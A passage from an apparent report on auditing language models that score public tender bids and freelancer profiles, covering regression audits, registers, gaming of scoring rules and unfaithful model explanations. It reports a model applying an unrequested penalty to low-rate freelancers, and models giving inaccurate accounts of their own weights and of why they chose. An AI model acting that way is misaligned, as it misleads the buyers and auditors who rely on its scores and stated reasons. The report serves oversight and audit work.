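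Real marks are noisier and the effects don't add up so neatly, so the auditor needs many versions. The hiring study combined 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions. A weighted sum of the features explained 90 per cent of the variation in the model's scores. A more flexible statistical method explained only 93 per cent, so the model behaved much as if it were adding points. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points out of 10.

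The regression also showed that the model took 0.3 to 0.6 points off freelancers whose daily rate differed from the client's target, including those who charged less, though nobody had asked it to. In its explanations, it described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. In a tender, such a model would lower a bid's quality score for a low price while the price formula rewarded it. The simplest protection is to remove prices from the text that the model marks.

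The recovered weights apply only to the task the auditor tested. When the same model ranked freelancers side by side, it gave more weight to skills and to personal characteristics such as perceived ethnicity than when it scored them one by one. It also applied stricter standards when the client was a large firm. An audit for one city's bus tender is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would weigh criteria for another city's cleaning contract.

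If the model picks winners without giving marks, the auditor can fit the regression to its choices, as Freedman and Toni did. In one version of their test, they replaced a real feature of a drug with an irrelevant one, such as how symmetrical the packaging was. The regression identified that feature as the main reason for a choice in under 2 per cent of cases. An auditor could add a similar dummy feature to the bus bids, since a large weight on it would show that the method is fitting noise.

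*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) shows that a simple regression can reverse the order of importance of two criteria if an evaluator's preferences are not a weighted sum and the sample is unbalanced. The paper's method assumes only that a better mark on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and it penalises departures from a weighted sum unless the data support them. On hotel ratings, it cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69 per cent, though this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. An auditor using invented bids can remove the imbalance by testing every combination of features equally often, but this is not possible with a buyer's past tenders.

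Their method can also audit people. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, turned marks for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall score. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16 per cent of decisions on papers would have changed if every reviewer had combined the marks in the same way. This supports using a formula to combine marks, for human committees as well as models.

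An audit that checks only whether the model picks the same winners as the committee can miss a wrong weighting. When Cao and colleagues gave one small model a list of criteria to follow, it agreed more often with the reference judgements, but its estimated weights moved further from the target. It was choosing more of the right answers for reasons not in its instructions.

### What audits and registers have achieved

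Sensitivity analysis has the best record, because it takes little work and often changes what people can claim. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks language models by how well they imitate survey respondents, using five weighted components, and repeats the ranking under three other sets of weights. In all of them, a simple statistical model fitted to the same respondents beat every language model. But the order of the language models changed considerably under one set, which had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the original order. The statistical model's lead is therefore solid, but a claim that one language model ranks above another often isn't. A tender relies on the second kind of claim, because the contract goes to the top-ranked bid.

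Algorithm registers, public lists of the automated systems that authorities use, have achieved less. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register gave the system's name and the responsible organisation, but only the American one had a field for appeals, and only the American and French ones had a field for external evaluation. The American inventory, the largest with 3,611 records, has fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information the researchers looked for, but on average its fields were only 55 per cent complete.

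Many AI systems are not registered. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations, 5 per cent of which were in the Dutch register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and had an incentive to classify them as low risk. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reported that state officials found six high-risk systems a year after reporting none.

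A bus manufacturer could learn from a register, before it bids, that a model will read its proposal, but European rules don't guarantee this. The EU's planned database covers high-risk systems, which don't include bid evaluation. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, add that the Commission's guidelines exclude simple methods such as linear regression from the definition of AI, so a register that adopts this definition may also miss fixed scoring rules. When a system is listed, the authority that runs it usually writes the entry, and nobody checks it independently.

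Registers seem to help the authority itself most. A Dutch study cited by Peljto and colleagues found that the entries were of little use to watchdogs, but that filling them in made officials consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. The one-page record might work the same way, since a city has to calculate its exchange rate before writing it down.

Audit offices have exposed gaps, but in these cases they mostly examined inventories and enforcement, not whether a system's scores were right. In February 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, the records contain little about how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. New York City requires employers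 to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement of that law "ineffective", partly because the city's own compliance reviews were inaccurate. Requiring audits does little good if nobody competent checks them. Tenders have an advantage here, because each losing bidder has a reason to check the scoring.

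### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Buyers worry that bidders will exploit a published scoring rule. Whether this is a problem depends on what the rule measures. Knox and colleagues distinguish rewards for a result that people want from rewards for behaviour that usually goes with it. If a city buying electric vehicles gives marks for a range of 400 kilometres and a firm fits a bigger battery to get them, the city gets the range it wanted. If it gives marks for the number of quality certificates, firms can collect certificates without improving quality. Lehtonen and Virtanen see an advantage in publishing the buyer's valuations because firms can then shape their bids to them.

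Publishing a relative price formula can make a tender easier to manipulate. Such a formula scores each price against the other bids, so a bidder can arrange for an ally to submit a losing bid that changes the ranking. Keeping the formula secret doesn't remove this weakness. The solution is to publish an absolute formula, which scores each price independently of the other bids.

Publishing the prompt is riskier, because firms could test drafts against it until one scored well. The city can publish the marking scale and disclose that it uses a model, but withhold the exact prompt until the award. To prove that it didn't change the prompt, the city can publish a digital fingerprint of the file before the deadline. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a single character.

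Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to an audit than suppliers suggest. An auditor can run matched tests using only the model's inputs and outputs, without seeing its parameters. If the test bids are invented, the city can publish them with the results. The logs of the real tender contain confidential designs, but each firm could receive the log of its own bid while a review body sees all of them.

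The cost depends on the type of audit. In a small town, one person with a spreadsheet can check the weights and formula, and a default template would shorten the work. A thorough model audit might use 20 invented bids in five versions, with 40 runs of each version, or 4,000 runs in total. At a hundred times the neutron facility's price per comparison, to allow for longer texts, that would cost about 1,800 dollars, roughly a quarter of what an average buyer spends on a whole tender. Staff time to write the test bids would probably cost more. A central purchasing body could run the audit once for school meals or cleaning and share the results with towns that use the same model, prompt and scale. A town that can't run such an audit or use another body's results should have people mark the bids.

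### When the model's reasons are wrong

Asking the model what it values would be much easier. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested this by training two versions of GPT-4o to make choices with known weights and then asking them what weights they used. The reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, which is far better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a tender in which a few points of weight can change the winner. Extra training on accurate reports improved the match, so models may become better at reporting their weights.

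Irrelevant text can also affect the explanation. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one of two candidate answers, the models' explanations shifted even where the verdict stayed the same. With ordinary prompts, 30 to 55 per cent of the explanations leaned towards the padded answer. A committee reading such an explanation would find praise for the longer bid and no mention of its length.

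The auditor should therefore treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. Freedman and Toni tested one model by deleting a feature from both options, or making it equal, and checking whether the choice changed. If the city's model gives B's delivery plan as the reason for its 90, staff can score the bid again without the plan. If the mark barely changes, the plan was not the reason. The regression can also be wrong, but the auditor can use it to make predictions about new bids and count the errors.
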